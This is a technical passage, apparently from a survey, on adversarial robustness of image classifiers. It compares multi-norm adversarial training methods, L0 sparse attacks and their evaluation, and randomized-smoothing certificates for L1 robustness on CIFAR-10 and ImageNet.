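The simplest approach is to attack every training image separately under L1, L2 and L-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on the three altered images. The average method uses all of them, and the maximum method uses only the one with the highest loss. Both need three complete attacks per image.

Multi steepest descent (MSD), which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines the three attacks into one. At each step it computes one gradient, tries the L1, L2 and L-infinity steps from the current image, and continues from whichever gives the highest loss. Each step needs three forward passes but only one backward pass, so MSD training takes about twice as much computation as training against a single norm.

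Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks L1, L2, or L-infinity at random for each batch. Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), from Croce and Hein, uses only L1 or L-infinity for each batch. Both take about as much compute as training against one norm.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii. Croce and Hein measured the times while fine-tuning the same architecture. Ordinary L-infinity training of that architecture took 151 seconds per epoch.

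| Method | Clean | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.6 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 479 |
| Maximum | 80.4 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 306 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 161 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 53.0 | 66.4 | 43.0 | 42.4 | 160 |

In every row, union accuracy is within two points of L-infinity accuracy, so almost every image classified correctly under the L-infinity attack is also classified correctly under the other two. The maximum method and MSD have the highest union accuracy because they focus more on L-infinity, which reduces their L1 robustness. The maximum method's L1 accuracy is 10.9 points below that of the L1-only network, while its L2 and L-infinity accuracies are within three points of the networks trained for those norms. E-AT's union accuracy is 1.6 points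 lower than the maximum method's, but it takes about a third of the time.

E-AT saves far more when it starts from a network that already resists one norm. It then chooses L1 for a batch with probability

$$\frac{r_1}{r_1+r_\infty},$$

where r₁ and r∞ are the network's recent error rates on L1-attacked and L-infinity-attacked training batches. An L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 has test errors of about 92% under L1 and 52% under L-infinity. If the training errors were similar, E-AT would begin by using L1 for about 64% of batches and move towards an even split as L1 robustness improved.

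Three epochs of this raised the ResNet-18's union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, about the same as full E-AT training. The L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 went from 8.1% to 51.2%, but its L-infinity accuracy fell by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the XCiT-S transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%. Its accuracy was lowest against L1 attacks, at 28.4% for a radius of 255, compared with 36.4% against L-infinity attacks with a radius of 4/255.

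### Why E-AT can leave out L2

E-AT relies on the convex-hull argument described earlier, that a linear classifier which resists two changes also resists any weighted average of them. Take the earlier example of a change that only L2 permits, which moves one pixel value by 0.3 and all the others by 0.0072. An attacker could build it by adding

- 23% of an L-infinity change that moves every value by 8/255, and
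- 77% of an L1 change that moves only the first value, by 0.38.

Both ingredients are permitted, so a linear classifier that resists all L1 and L-infinity changes must resist this one too.

Real networks come close to this prediction. The E-AT network was never trained on L2 attacks, yet its accuracy against them is 66.4%, only 2.3 points below the L2-trained network's. Tramèr and Boneh attacked their jointly trained CIFAR-10 network with mixtures of L1 and L-infinity changes. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.0%, whereas a linear classifier would have lost no accuracy.

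*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tests an L2 radius of 1.5, well beyond the 0.61 that the argument covers, and keeps the other two radii at their usual values. E-AT, which does not train on L2 attacks, had an L2 accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.7% for the maximum method, which does. Leaving L2 attacks out of training is therefore safe only while the L2 radius is small enough.

The radii also determine which norm limits union accuracy. When Jiang and Singh lowered the L-infinity radius to 2/255, E-AT reached 73.3% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but 55.4% under L1 attacks, which was also its union accuracy.

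### RAMP

Jiang and Singh noticed that one epoch of L1 fine-tuning destroys much of a network's L-infinity robustness. They designed their training method, RAMP, to prevent this.

One training method generates an L1 and an L-infinity attack for each image and trains on the one with the higher loss. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the L-infinity attack, it also penalises differences between the network's predictions for the two attacked versions. As a result, the network loses less of its existing L-infinity robustness when it learns to resist L1 attacks.

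The second part of RAMP is meant to preserve accuracy on clean (unaltered) images. From the same starting weights, RAMP trains one copy of the network for an epoch on clean images and another on attacked images, then compares the weight updates layer by layer. It mixes part of the clean update into the adversarial one in layers where the two point in broadly the same direction, and discards the clean update where they point in opposite directions. The extra epoch on clean images takes 6 seconds, compared with 78 for a standard adversarial epoch. RAMP takes longer to train than E-AT but less time than the maximum method.

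Jiang and Singh choose to attack the two norms whose permitted sets have the largest volumes, which they say are L1 and L-infinity at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. But by the standard volume formulas, which ignore the box constraint, the L2 set is larger than the L1 set. The convex-hull argument is a better reason for choosing L1 and L-infinity.

A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP reached 81.2% clean accuracy, and 48.3% under L1, 65.8% under L2 and 46.0% under L-infinity attacks. Its union accuracy was 44.6%, which is 0.6 points above the maximum method's, about as much as results vary between runs. With a weaker penalty, RAMP matched the maximum method's union accuracy of 44.0% and had 1.7 points higher clean accuracy.

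The gains from fine-tuning look larger. On the WideResNet-70-16, RAMP reached 53.3% union accuracy, compared with 51.6% for E-AT in the same tests. On ImageNet, it reached 29.1% with XCiT-S and 20.9% with a ResNet-50, while E-AT reached 23.4% and 17.8%. However, Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% and 21.7% for E-AT on those two networks, and their ResNet-50 figure is higher than RAMP's. Different test images may explain the discrepancy, but RAMP's lead on ImageNet is less certain than Jiang and Singh's comparison suggests.

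### Multi-norm training in 2026

RAMP's 53.3% still appears to be the best published union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, about 20 points below the L-infinity record. The comparison is unfair because multi-norm training, like L1 training, has used far fewer extra images than L-infinity training.

*S2O* extends RAMP's framework with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports the highest union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 at the two nonstandard sets of radii that Jiang and Singh used to test RAMP.

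*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design that avoids making one set of weights serve every norm. The design uses a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several alternative versions and a router chooses one for each input.

1. Train one network against L1 attacks and another against L-infinity attacks.
2. Connect their weights with a curve, and use MSD to train the curve so that the networks along it resist all three norms.
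3. Pick four networks from the curve, the best on unaltered images and the best under each norm. Exclude any whose weakest norm is more than two points below the best available.
4. Copy the three most sensitive layers from each of the four, share the remaining layers, and fine-tune the copied layers and the routers.

The exclusion rule matters because an attacker can try to manipulate the router as well as fool the classifier. An L-infinity attacker would benefit if the router sent an image to an expert that is robust only to L1 attacks.

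On CIFAR-100, this network reached 58.3% clean accuracy and 28.4% accuracy under L1 attacks, compared with 54.7% and 24.9% for MSD. Its union accuracy was 2.4 points higher than that of the better of the two methods Zhang and Wang compared it with. They did not compare it with E-AT or RAMP, so how it ranks among current methods is unknown. Training it on CIFAR-100 also takes a lot of compute, with 150 epochs for each of the two starting networks and another 100 for the curve and the fine-tuning.

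Training against both L1 and L-infinity attacks can take about as long as training against L-infinity alone. Yan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-20 for 100 epochs in 51 hours 59 minutes with alternating L1 and L-infinity attacks, and in 51 hours 47 minutes with only L-infinity attacks. But L1 robustness can still mostly disappear during training. In a run with Muon, a recent rule for updating weights, L1 accuracy fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the end, while L-infinity accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9% and clean accuracy rose by ten points.

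Yan and colleagues describe this as robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on test images late in training. A large drop in robustness for one norm alone, together with rising clean accuracy, looks more like catastrophic overfitting to the L1 attack. Measuring L1 accuracy on the training images would help distinguish the two, since robust overfitting would leave it high.

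## Are attacks limited to a few pixels harder to defend against than L1 attacks?

L1 attacks tend to make sparse changes, but they can succeed without them. Shirian and colleagues ran three L1 attacks on ordinary networks, in 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, and capped how much any one value could change. In every combination, some cap of 32/255 or less left the attack with at least 95% of its original success rate, and the median was 97%. The attacks made up for the cap by changing more values.

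An L0 limit forces attacks to be sparse. The attacker can change only a fixed number of pixels, usually 20 on CIFAR-10, but can give each of them any colour. Changing 20 pixels alters up to 60 of the image's 3,072 values, each of which can be set anywhere in its range.

The set of permitted changes is not convex. Suppose an image has two values and the attacker may change only one. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both within the limit, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), changes both values and exceeds it. An attack therefore has to jump from one choice of pixels to another, and there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image.

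### The L1 ball as a convex version of the L0 limit

The convex hull of the L0 set is the set of all weighted averages of the changes it permits. If every value could move by up to 1 in either direction, the hull of all changes to at most k values would be the set of changes with an L1 norm of at most k that move no value by more than 1. L1 is therefore the natural convex substitute for a limit on the number of changed values.

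Changing 12 values uses at most 12 units of L1 budget, because no value can move by more than 1. A network that resists every L1 attack at radius 12 must therefore also resist every attack on 12 values. At matched budgets, a network's true robust accuracy can't be lower under L0 than under L1. If L0 attacks are harder to defend against, the difficulty must come from finding strong attacks and training on them.

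However, the usual budgets for the two attacks don't match. A 20-pixel change can have an L1 norm of up to 60, five times the usual radius of 12. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the 60 color values in those pixels to 0 or 1 at random gives an L1 norm of about 30. A radius of 12 is only certain to cover changes to up to four pixels.

### How Sparse-PGD chooses pixels

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, split the attack into where to change the image and by how much. They write the change as

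$$\delta = p \odot m ,$$

where p holds a proposed change for every value, and m is a mask that equals 1 at the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel and derives the mask from the scores. With a budget of k pixels, it works as follows.

1. Start with random proposed changes and random scores.
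2. Select the k pixels with the highest scores and apply the proposed changes there.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image.
4. Update the proposed changes with a sign step, as in L-infinity PGD, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
5. Update the scores in the direction that raises the loss.
6. If the selection has stayed the same for three steps and the attack has still not succeeded, draw new random scores.

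If four pixels have scores (2.0, 1.1, 1.0, −0.5) and the budget is two pixels, the attack selects the first two. If an update changes the scores to (1.9, 1.0, 1.2, −0.4), the third pixel replaces the second. A smaller update that left the scores in the same order would not change the selection, so the search easily gets stuck and needs the restarts in step 6.

One version of the attack updates the proposed changes only at the selected pixels. The other updates them at every pixel, so that a pixel already has a sensible proposed change when the attack selects it. Sparse-AutoAttack, the usual test of L0 robustness, combines both versions with Sparse-RS, a black-box random search that swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if it helps. Each part runs for up to 10,000 iterations.

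Zhong and Liu also trained networks with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD per batch. They call the method sAT when it uses the ordinary adversarial loss and sTRADES when it uses the TRADES loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, with robust accuracy measured by Sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Against L-infinity (four networks) | 84.6 to 92.4 | 5.3 to 6.7 |
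| Against L2 (four networks) | 89.8 to 95.2 | 4.9 to 14.1 |
| Against L1, with L1-APGD | 80.7 | 16.9 |
| Against L1, with Fast-EG-L1 | 76.2 | 16.8 |
| Against L0, with PGD₀ | 77.5 | 2.4 |
| Against L0, with sAT | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| Against L0, with sTRADES | 89.8 | 61.7 |

Training on L1 attacks gives more L0 robustness than training on L2 or L-infinity attacks, as we would expect if the L1 ball is the closest convex match to the L0 ball. It still gives far less than training on sparse attacks. But training on a weak sparse attack is worse than not using one. PGD₀, an older method, takes gradient steps and projects the result onto the L0 set. The network trained with it was 56.0% accurate under PGD₀ but only 2.4% accurate under Sparse-AutoAttack, much like the L1 networks that resisted SLIDE but few other attacks.

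### How far can we trust the 20-pixel figures?

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but setting a pixel to a new colour is a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel. It was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine RobustBench networks. On the sAT and sTRADES networks it was negative, at −0.29 and −0.13, so pixels with larger predicted effects tended to have smaller actual effects.

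Sparse-PGD accepts every gradient-based move, whether or not it improves the attack. On the sTRADES network, its better version left 80.5% of test images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, which doesn't use the gradient, left 61.4%. A simple model in the same work shows why checking each move matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels help the attacker, and a 20-pixel attack succeeds once it includes 10 of them. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every move succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps pixels at random but keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

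The new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose swaps and the measured loss to accept or reject them. On 2,000 test images, the sTRADES network's robust accuracy was 58.0% under GRS, compared with 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack. For the sAT network, the figures were 34.8% and 35.2%, a difference within the noise. Across 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack in eight and significantly weaker in one, with less than half of the maximum computation.

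These corrections are modest, but Zhong and Liu's own experiments imply a much larger one. They also attacked their networks with square patches, which limit the changed pixels to a few compact blocks.

| Network | Scattered pixels | Square patches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 61.7 (20 pixels) | 46.7 (two patches of 3 × 3) |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 61.2 (200 pixels) | 10.0 (two patches of 10 × 10) |

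Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, and two 10 × 10 patches cover at most 200. Every patch attack in the table is therefore within the L0 limit for scattered-pixel attacks, although Zhong and Liu treat patches as an unseen type of perturbation. A perfect scattered-pixel attack would do at least as well as the patch attacks, so the true robust accuracy is at most 46.7% for the CIFAR-10 network and 10.0% for the ImageNet-100 network.

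Sparse-AutoAttack probably misses the patches because it would have to build a block of neighbouring pixels piece by piece, and half a block may not raise the loss. GRS also swaps individual pixels, and its 58.0% is still more than 11 points above the limit set by the patches. L0 robustness seems considerably harder to measure than L1 robustness, where the best attacks usually give results within a few points of each other.

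### One attack step finds the wrong pixels

Cutting the 20 training steps to one makes L0 training fail much worse than most L1 methods. Zhong and colleagues found that sAT's robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0%, and sTRADES's from 61.7% to 31.0%. These figures come from Sparse-AutoAttack, so the nonzero ones may be too high.

The failure looks different from the sudden collapse in L-infinity training. Clean accuracy swings up and down throughout the run, even near the end, and the network is more accurate on training images altered by the one-step attack than on unaltered ones. Starting from random noise doesn't prevent the failure.

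In L-infinity training, a collapsed network often fails partway along the attack step, so a shorter step can reveal the collapse. Zhong and colleagues checked whether this is also true for attacks limited to a few pixels. They took the change found by a one-step, 20-pixel attack, applied only a fraction of it, and measured the accuracy of three networks trained with one-step sAT. The last row gives the networks' accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack.

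| Fraction of the change applied | Trained with 20 pixels | Trained with 40 pixels | Trained with 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 70.2 | 32.5 |
| 0.2 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 24.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 41.5 |
| 0.6 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 65.2 |
| 0.8 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| All | 90.4 | 89.6 | 67.6 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack instead | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Applying a fifth of the change does some damage, so the size of the change matters somewhat. But no fraction lowers the 20-pixel network's accuracy below 69.1%. Successful attacks exist for every image, so the ones this method misses must change other pixels.

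A direct comparison of the pixels supports the same conclusion. On networks trained with 20-step sAT, Zhong and colleagues counted the pixels where a one-step change differed from the one found by Sparse-AutoAttack, then divided by the number of pixels each attack was allowed to change. The result was between about 1.75 and 2, where 2 means that the two changes have no pixels in common. With a budget of 20 pixels, they could share at most five.

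Remedies that adjust the step size can't correct a poor choice of pixels. Zhong and colleagues tried eight existing remedies, and NuAT did best with the 51.9% mentioned earlier, almost ten points below 20-step sTRADES. The other seven scored between 0.0% and 14.1%, even after a thorough search for good settings.

Training with a larger pixel budget than the test allows also helps the training attack find the pixels that the test attack will change. Zhong and colleagues found that the pixels changed in 20-step training overlapped more with those changed by Sparse-AutoAttack at test time when the training budget was larger. Some of this increase is due to chance, because 120 randomly chosen pixels would include about 12% of the test attack's pixels, compared with 2% for 20 random pixels. One-step sAT did worse with the larger budget. At 120 pixels, the network still had no robustness, and its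 clean accuracy was only 32.5%.

### How far the training gradient can jump

The swings in clean accuracy suggest that a small update to the weights can change the next update a great deal. Zhong and colleagues explain this with the theorem mentioned earlier. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights before and after an update, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst permitted changes to the same image at those weights. If the network's outputs are smooth, the adversarial loss L_ε satisfies

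$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(x,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(x,\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta .$$

L_θ limits how fast the network's outputs change with the weights, and the other two constants limit how fast the gradient of those outputs changes with the weights and with the image.

The first term on the right shrinks to zero as the update gets smaller, but the second may not. A tiny update can change which set of pixels is the worst to perturb, and the gradient may then jump by an amount proportional to the distance between δ₁ and δ₂. The last term doesn't shrink either, but it doesn't depend on that distance.

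For each kind of attack, we can work out the largest possible L2 distance between two altered versions of the same image. For L0, Zhong and colleagues use a training budget of 120 pixels, or 360 values. Two attacks could each change a different set of 360 values by 1, so the altered images would differ by 1 in 720 places, giving a distance of √720, or about 26.8. For L1, they use the Fast-EG-L1 training radius of 24, so the images could differ by 1 in 48 places, giving √48, or about 6.9.

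| Attack and training budget | Largest L2 distance | Largest L1 distance | Largest L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 120 pixels | 26.8 | 720 | 1 |
| L1, 24 | 6.9 | 48 | 1 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 3.5 | 193 | 0.06 |
| L2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 55 | 1 |

L0 allows by far the largest jump in the L2 column, partly because its training budget is larger than its test budget. But with 20 pixels, the distance would still be about 11.0, compared with 4.9 for L1 at radius 12.

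The order of the other attacks depends on the norm used to measure distance, which the theorem does not specify. L1 attacks allow larger jumps than L-infinity attacks in the L2 norm, but smaller ones in the L1 norm. The bound alone therefore can't show that L1 training is rougher than L-infinity training. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the L0 distance is always by far the largest, but in the L-infinity norm it only equals the L1 and L2 distances. Their appendix also gives 24 instead of 48 for the L1 distance under L1 attacks, and its figure of 1 for L2 attacks holds only in norms with an exponent of 2 or more.

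Measurements on trained networks give better evidence. Zhong and colleagues estimated the curvature of the adversarial loss from the largest eigenvalues of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. A large eigenvalue means the loss's slope changes quickly in some direction. The L0 loss had higher curvature than the L1, L2 and L-infinity losses.

The loss plots described earlier also show the difference. Even for an L0 network trained with a budget of a single pixel, the loss ranged from roughly 20 to 60, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the L1 network. The networks came from one-step training, so a training failure may have added to the roughness of the L0 loss rather than resulted from it.

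### Smoothing the loss with Fast-LS-L0

If a rough loss makes choosing the wrong pixels more damaging, a smoother loss should help even when the attack still takes only one step. Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways.

They replace the usual label, which gives all the probability to the correct class, with a soft label based on the network's earlier predictions. With three classes, a label of (1, 0, 0) might become (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). Their bound on how fast the loss can change with the weights is proportional to the share of the label that lies on classes whose predicted probability rises. That share can be 1 with the original label but not with the soft label, because the predicted probabilities add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. But the share in this example could still be 0.95, so the guaranteed improvement is small and the case for soft labels rests mainly on experiments.

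Mixing clean and adversarial loss has a more direct effect. In its simplest form, the trainer minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\max_{\delta\in S(x)}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where S(x) is the set of permitted changes and α is between 0 and 1. The clean part contains no attack, so its gradient can't jump when the worst pixels change. With α at 0.5, the part of the gradient that can jump has half its former weight. Lowering α further would make training smoother still, but it would also weaken the pressure to resist attacks.

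TRADES is a more elaborate mixture that adds its penalty on differing outputs to the clean loss. In the one-step results, replacing the ordinary adversarial loss with TRADES raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 31.0%.

Zhong and colleagues call their full one-step method Fast-LS-L0, where "LS" stands for loss smoothing. They report that it reached 63.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 minutes of training. Their best 20-step method reached 65.5% but took 5 hours and 22 minutes, more than six times as long. Fast-LS-L0 scored slightly higher than the original 20-step sTRADES, which reached 61.7%.

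This gap is smaller than the 5.5 points between Fast-EG-L1 and multi-step L1 training, which is surprising if L0 training is the harder problem. The reason is probably that Fast-LS-L0 changes the labels and the loss as well as the attack, while Fast-EG-L1 changes only the attack. The comparison would be fairer if Fast-EG-L1 used the same smoothing, and the good L1 results of NuAT and of Sriramanan and colleagues' output penalty suggest that this might help.

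The small gap between Fast-LS-L0 and 20-step training also depends on Sparse-AutoAttack finding weaknesses equally well in both networks. If one-step training left more weaknesses to compact blocks of pixels, Sparse-AutoAttack could miss them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* evaluates a stronger attack on sAT and sTRADES but not on Fast-LS-L0, so its results do not show whether this happens. Attacking both networks with two 3 × 3 patches would test this with little compute.

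## Is L1 robustness also harder to guarantee by proof?

Patch attacks exposed weaknesses that Sparse-AutoAttack had missed, and any test based on attacks can miss weaknesses too. Only a proof, or certificate, can rule out every change within the radius that would fool the classifier. Certified accuracy, the lower bound mentioned earlier, is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have such a proof. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) notes that stronger attacks later broke most of the defences that had no certificate.

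L1 robustness is easier to certify than L-infinity robustness in one respect, because the best general method gives an L1 radius that does not shrink as images get larger. But the radii it has certified on CIFAR-10 are at most about a third of the radius of 12 used in the usual attack tests.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Exact verification methods can determine whether an adversarial change exists, but they are too slow for large networks. Faster methods are conservative, so they fail to certify some safe images. Randomized smoothing can handle large networks because it uses only the network's outputs, not its internal structure.

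1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, the base classifier.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the base classifier. It depends on p, a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class to a noisy copy. Yang and colleagues use 64 copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to estimate p. They issue no certificate unless p is above one half. The estimate has a 0.1% chance of being too high, so the guarantee is not quite absolute. Certificates are also slow to compute. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) notes that researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

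### The L1 guarantee for uniform noise

Suppose the noise shifts each pixel value independently by a random amount, uniform between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of an image x then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, centred on x. If an attacker adds a change δ, the noisy copies fill an identical cube shifted by δ. Along the direction of value i, the cubes overlap for a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ) of their length, so the share of their volume that they have in common is

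$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\left(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}\right)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda},$$

provided that no value moves by more than 2λ. With λ = 2, for example, moving one value by 0.4 and another by 0.8 leaves an overlap of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the bound on the right gives 70%.

Inside the overlap, the base classifier sees the same noisy images with the same probability, so the attacker gains nothing there. At worst, every vote outside the overlap switches away from the winning class. Its probability therefore falls by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), and it keeps its majority as long as

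$$p-\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}>\frac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \|\delta\|_1<2\lambda\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

If p = 0.9 and λ = 2, the certified radius is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) credit this result to a 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues.

The radius can never exceed λ, even if the vote is unanimous, so a large radius requires strong noise. With λ = 2, the noise can shift a value by up to twice its range. Levine and Feizi point out that a noisy value between 1 − λ and λ is equally likely whatever the original value was, so it carries no information about the original. On average, only one value in 2λ falls outside this range, which is a quarter of the values when λ = 2.

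The base classifier therefore has to train on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise gave 10.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

### Why larger images do not shrink the L1 radius

The formula does not depend on the number of pixel values, because an L1 limit caps the sum of the changes however many values there are. An L-infinity limit caps only each individual change, so the sum can grow with the number of values. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the changes to a CIFAR-10 image can add up to 96.4, and with λ = 2 the two cubes would then share less than a ten-billionth of their volume.

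Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With standard deviation σ, it gives an L2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve lies. This radius doesn't depend on the number of values d either. But an L-infinity change of ε can have an L2 length of ε√d, so the L-infinity radius that follows from the L2 guarantee shrinks as 1/√d. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its L-infinity radius is seven times smaller for the same σ and p.

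Three results from 2020 show that a cleverer choice of noise cannot avoid this for norms above L2.

- *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) assumes that every value receives independent noise from the same distribution. The largest Lp radius that smoothing can certify for all base classifiers then shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p).
- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier at radius ε. For 99% of the values, the average squared noise must grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p)·ε². For L-infinity, the noise on each value therefore grows as √d and eventually swamps the image.
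- Yang and colleagues even allow the noise distribution to vary from image to image. They assume only that the certificate relies on how often the base classifier gives each label. Smoothing then cannot achieve useful certified accuracy beyond a radius of order min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

For L1 and L2, the last expression equals 1 at any image size, so the limit does not shrink with dimension. The limit itself is not necessarily 1, because the result leaves out constant factors.

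This also holds for L2, although a theorem cited in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) may seem to contradict it. For any continuous noise distribution symmetric about zero, the theorem caps the L2 radius at 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. The length of Gaussian noise grows as σ√d, so the √d terms cancel and leave a cap of about 5σ. The L2 radius shrinks only if the length of the noise grows more slowly than √d.

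All these limits concern certificates that use only the base classifier's votes. They do not cover certificates that use properties of the network itself, such as a bound on how fast its outputs can change with the image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys networks whose architecture enforces such a bound.

### Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise

Smoothing against L1 attacks began with Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than a bell curve. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer and colleagues took this noise from methods for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Those methods add enough noise that changing one person's record barely affects the result. Lecuyer and colleagues applied the same mathematics to changes in pixel values, with noise proportional to the size of the attack they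 wanted to resist. Teng and colleagues later derived a better guarantee for the same noise.

Yang and colleagues give one formula for these guarantees. For a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each value, the L1 radius is the p-quantile of the noise on a single value, which is the amount the noise stays below with probability p. For uniform noise between −2 and 2, the 0.9-quantile is 1.6, the same radius as before. The table compares three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation as this uniform noise, about 1.15.

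| Noise | Radius at p = 0.6 | Radius at p = 0.9 | Radius at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| Gaussian | 0.29 | 1.48 | 2.69 |
| Laplace | 0.18 | 1.31 | 3.19 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, and Laplace noise when it is nearly unanimous. The vote also depends on how well a network can learn to classify images with each kind of noise added. Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise gave higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise at every radius they tested.

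### Counting the votes exactly

Levine and Feizi removed the 0.1% chance of error by replacing added noise with random splits. When λ is at least one half, each pixel value goes through these steps.

1. Draw a split point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s is below 1, it cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces. Replace the value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it.
3. If s is 1 or more, replace the value with 0.5, which carries no information.

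Suppose λ = 2 and an attacker raises a value from 0.2 to 0.5. The base classifier's input changes only if s falls between 0.2 and 0.5, which has probability 0.3/4, or 7.5%. Adding up these probabilities for all the values gives at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), the same bound as for uniform noise.

But this sum is valid even if the split points are not independent, so a single random number can set them all, with a fixed offset for each value. An 8-bit image then has only 2λ × 255 possible noisy versions, or about 3,090 at the strongest noise Levine and Feizi tested (λ ≈ 6.1). The base classifier can process all of them in 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for 100,000 samples of uniform noise.

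This shortcut does not work with added noise, because giving every value the same random shift would preserve the differences between values. A classifier that used only those differences could always distinguish (0.8, 0.2) from (0.6, 0.4), however strong the noise.

Exact counts also give a larger radius when several classes split the losing votes. If the winner has a share p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the radius is λ(p_A − p_B). With λ = 2, a winner with 60% and a runner-up with 10% give a radius of 1.0. A certificate based only on the winner's share must hold even if the runner-up has the remaining 40%, so its radius is 0.4.

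Besides sampling error, rounding also creates a gap between the theorem and its implementation. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voracek and Hein (2023) showed that rounding stored numbers can lead to false certificates on CIFAR-10. Their corrected procedure is about as fast as the original and gave very similar certificates for the networks they tested, so the flaw probably has little effect on published figures.

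### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets where available. Levine and Feizi measured the last two columns and chose the best noise level for each radius, so the rows describe different networks. The figures for Lecuyer and colleagues' guarantee come from Lin and colleagues.

| L1 radius | Laplace, Lecuyer | Laplace, Teng | Uniform | Deterministic splits |
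|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.7 | 61 | 70.5 (84.0) | 72.3 (81.5) |
| 1 | 33.2 | 39 | 58.4 (78.7) | 63.1 (77.9) |
| 2 | 17.0 | 16 | 43.2 (73.1) | 51.3 (68.0) |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7 | 26.0 (62.5) | 42.7 (65.4) |
| 4 | – | 3 | 17.1 (53.4) | 33.6 (65.4) |

Levine and Feizi also tried stability training, which rewards the network for giving similar outputs on clean and noisy images. At radius 4, it raised certified accuracy to 27.1% for uniform noise and 36.5% for deterministic splits, with clean accuracies of 57.5% and 55.0%.

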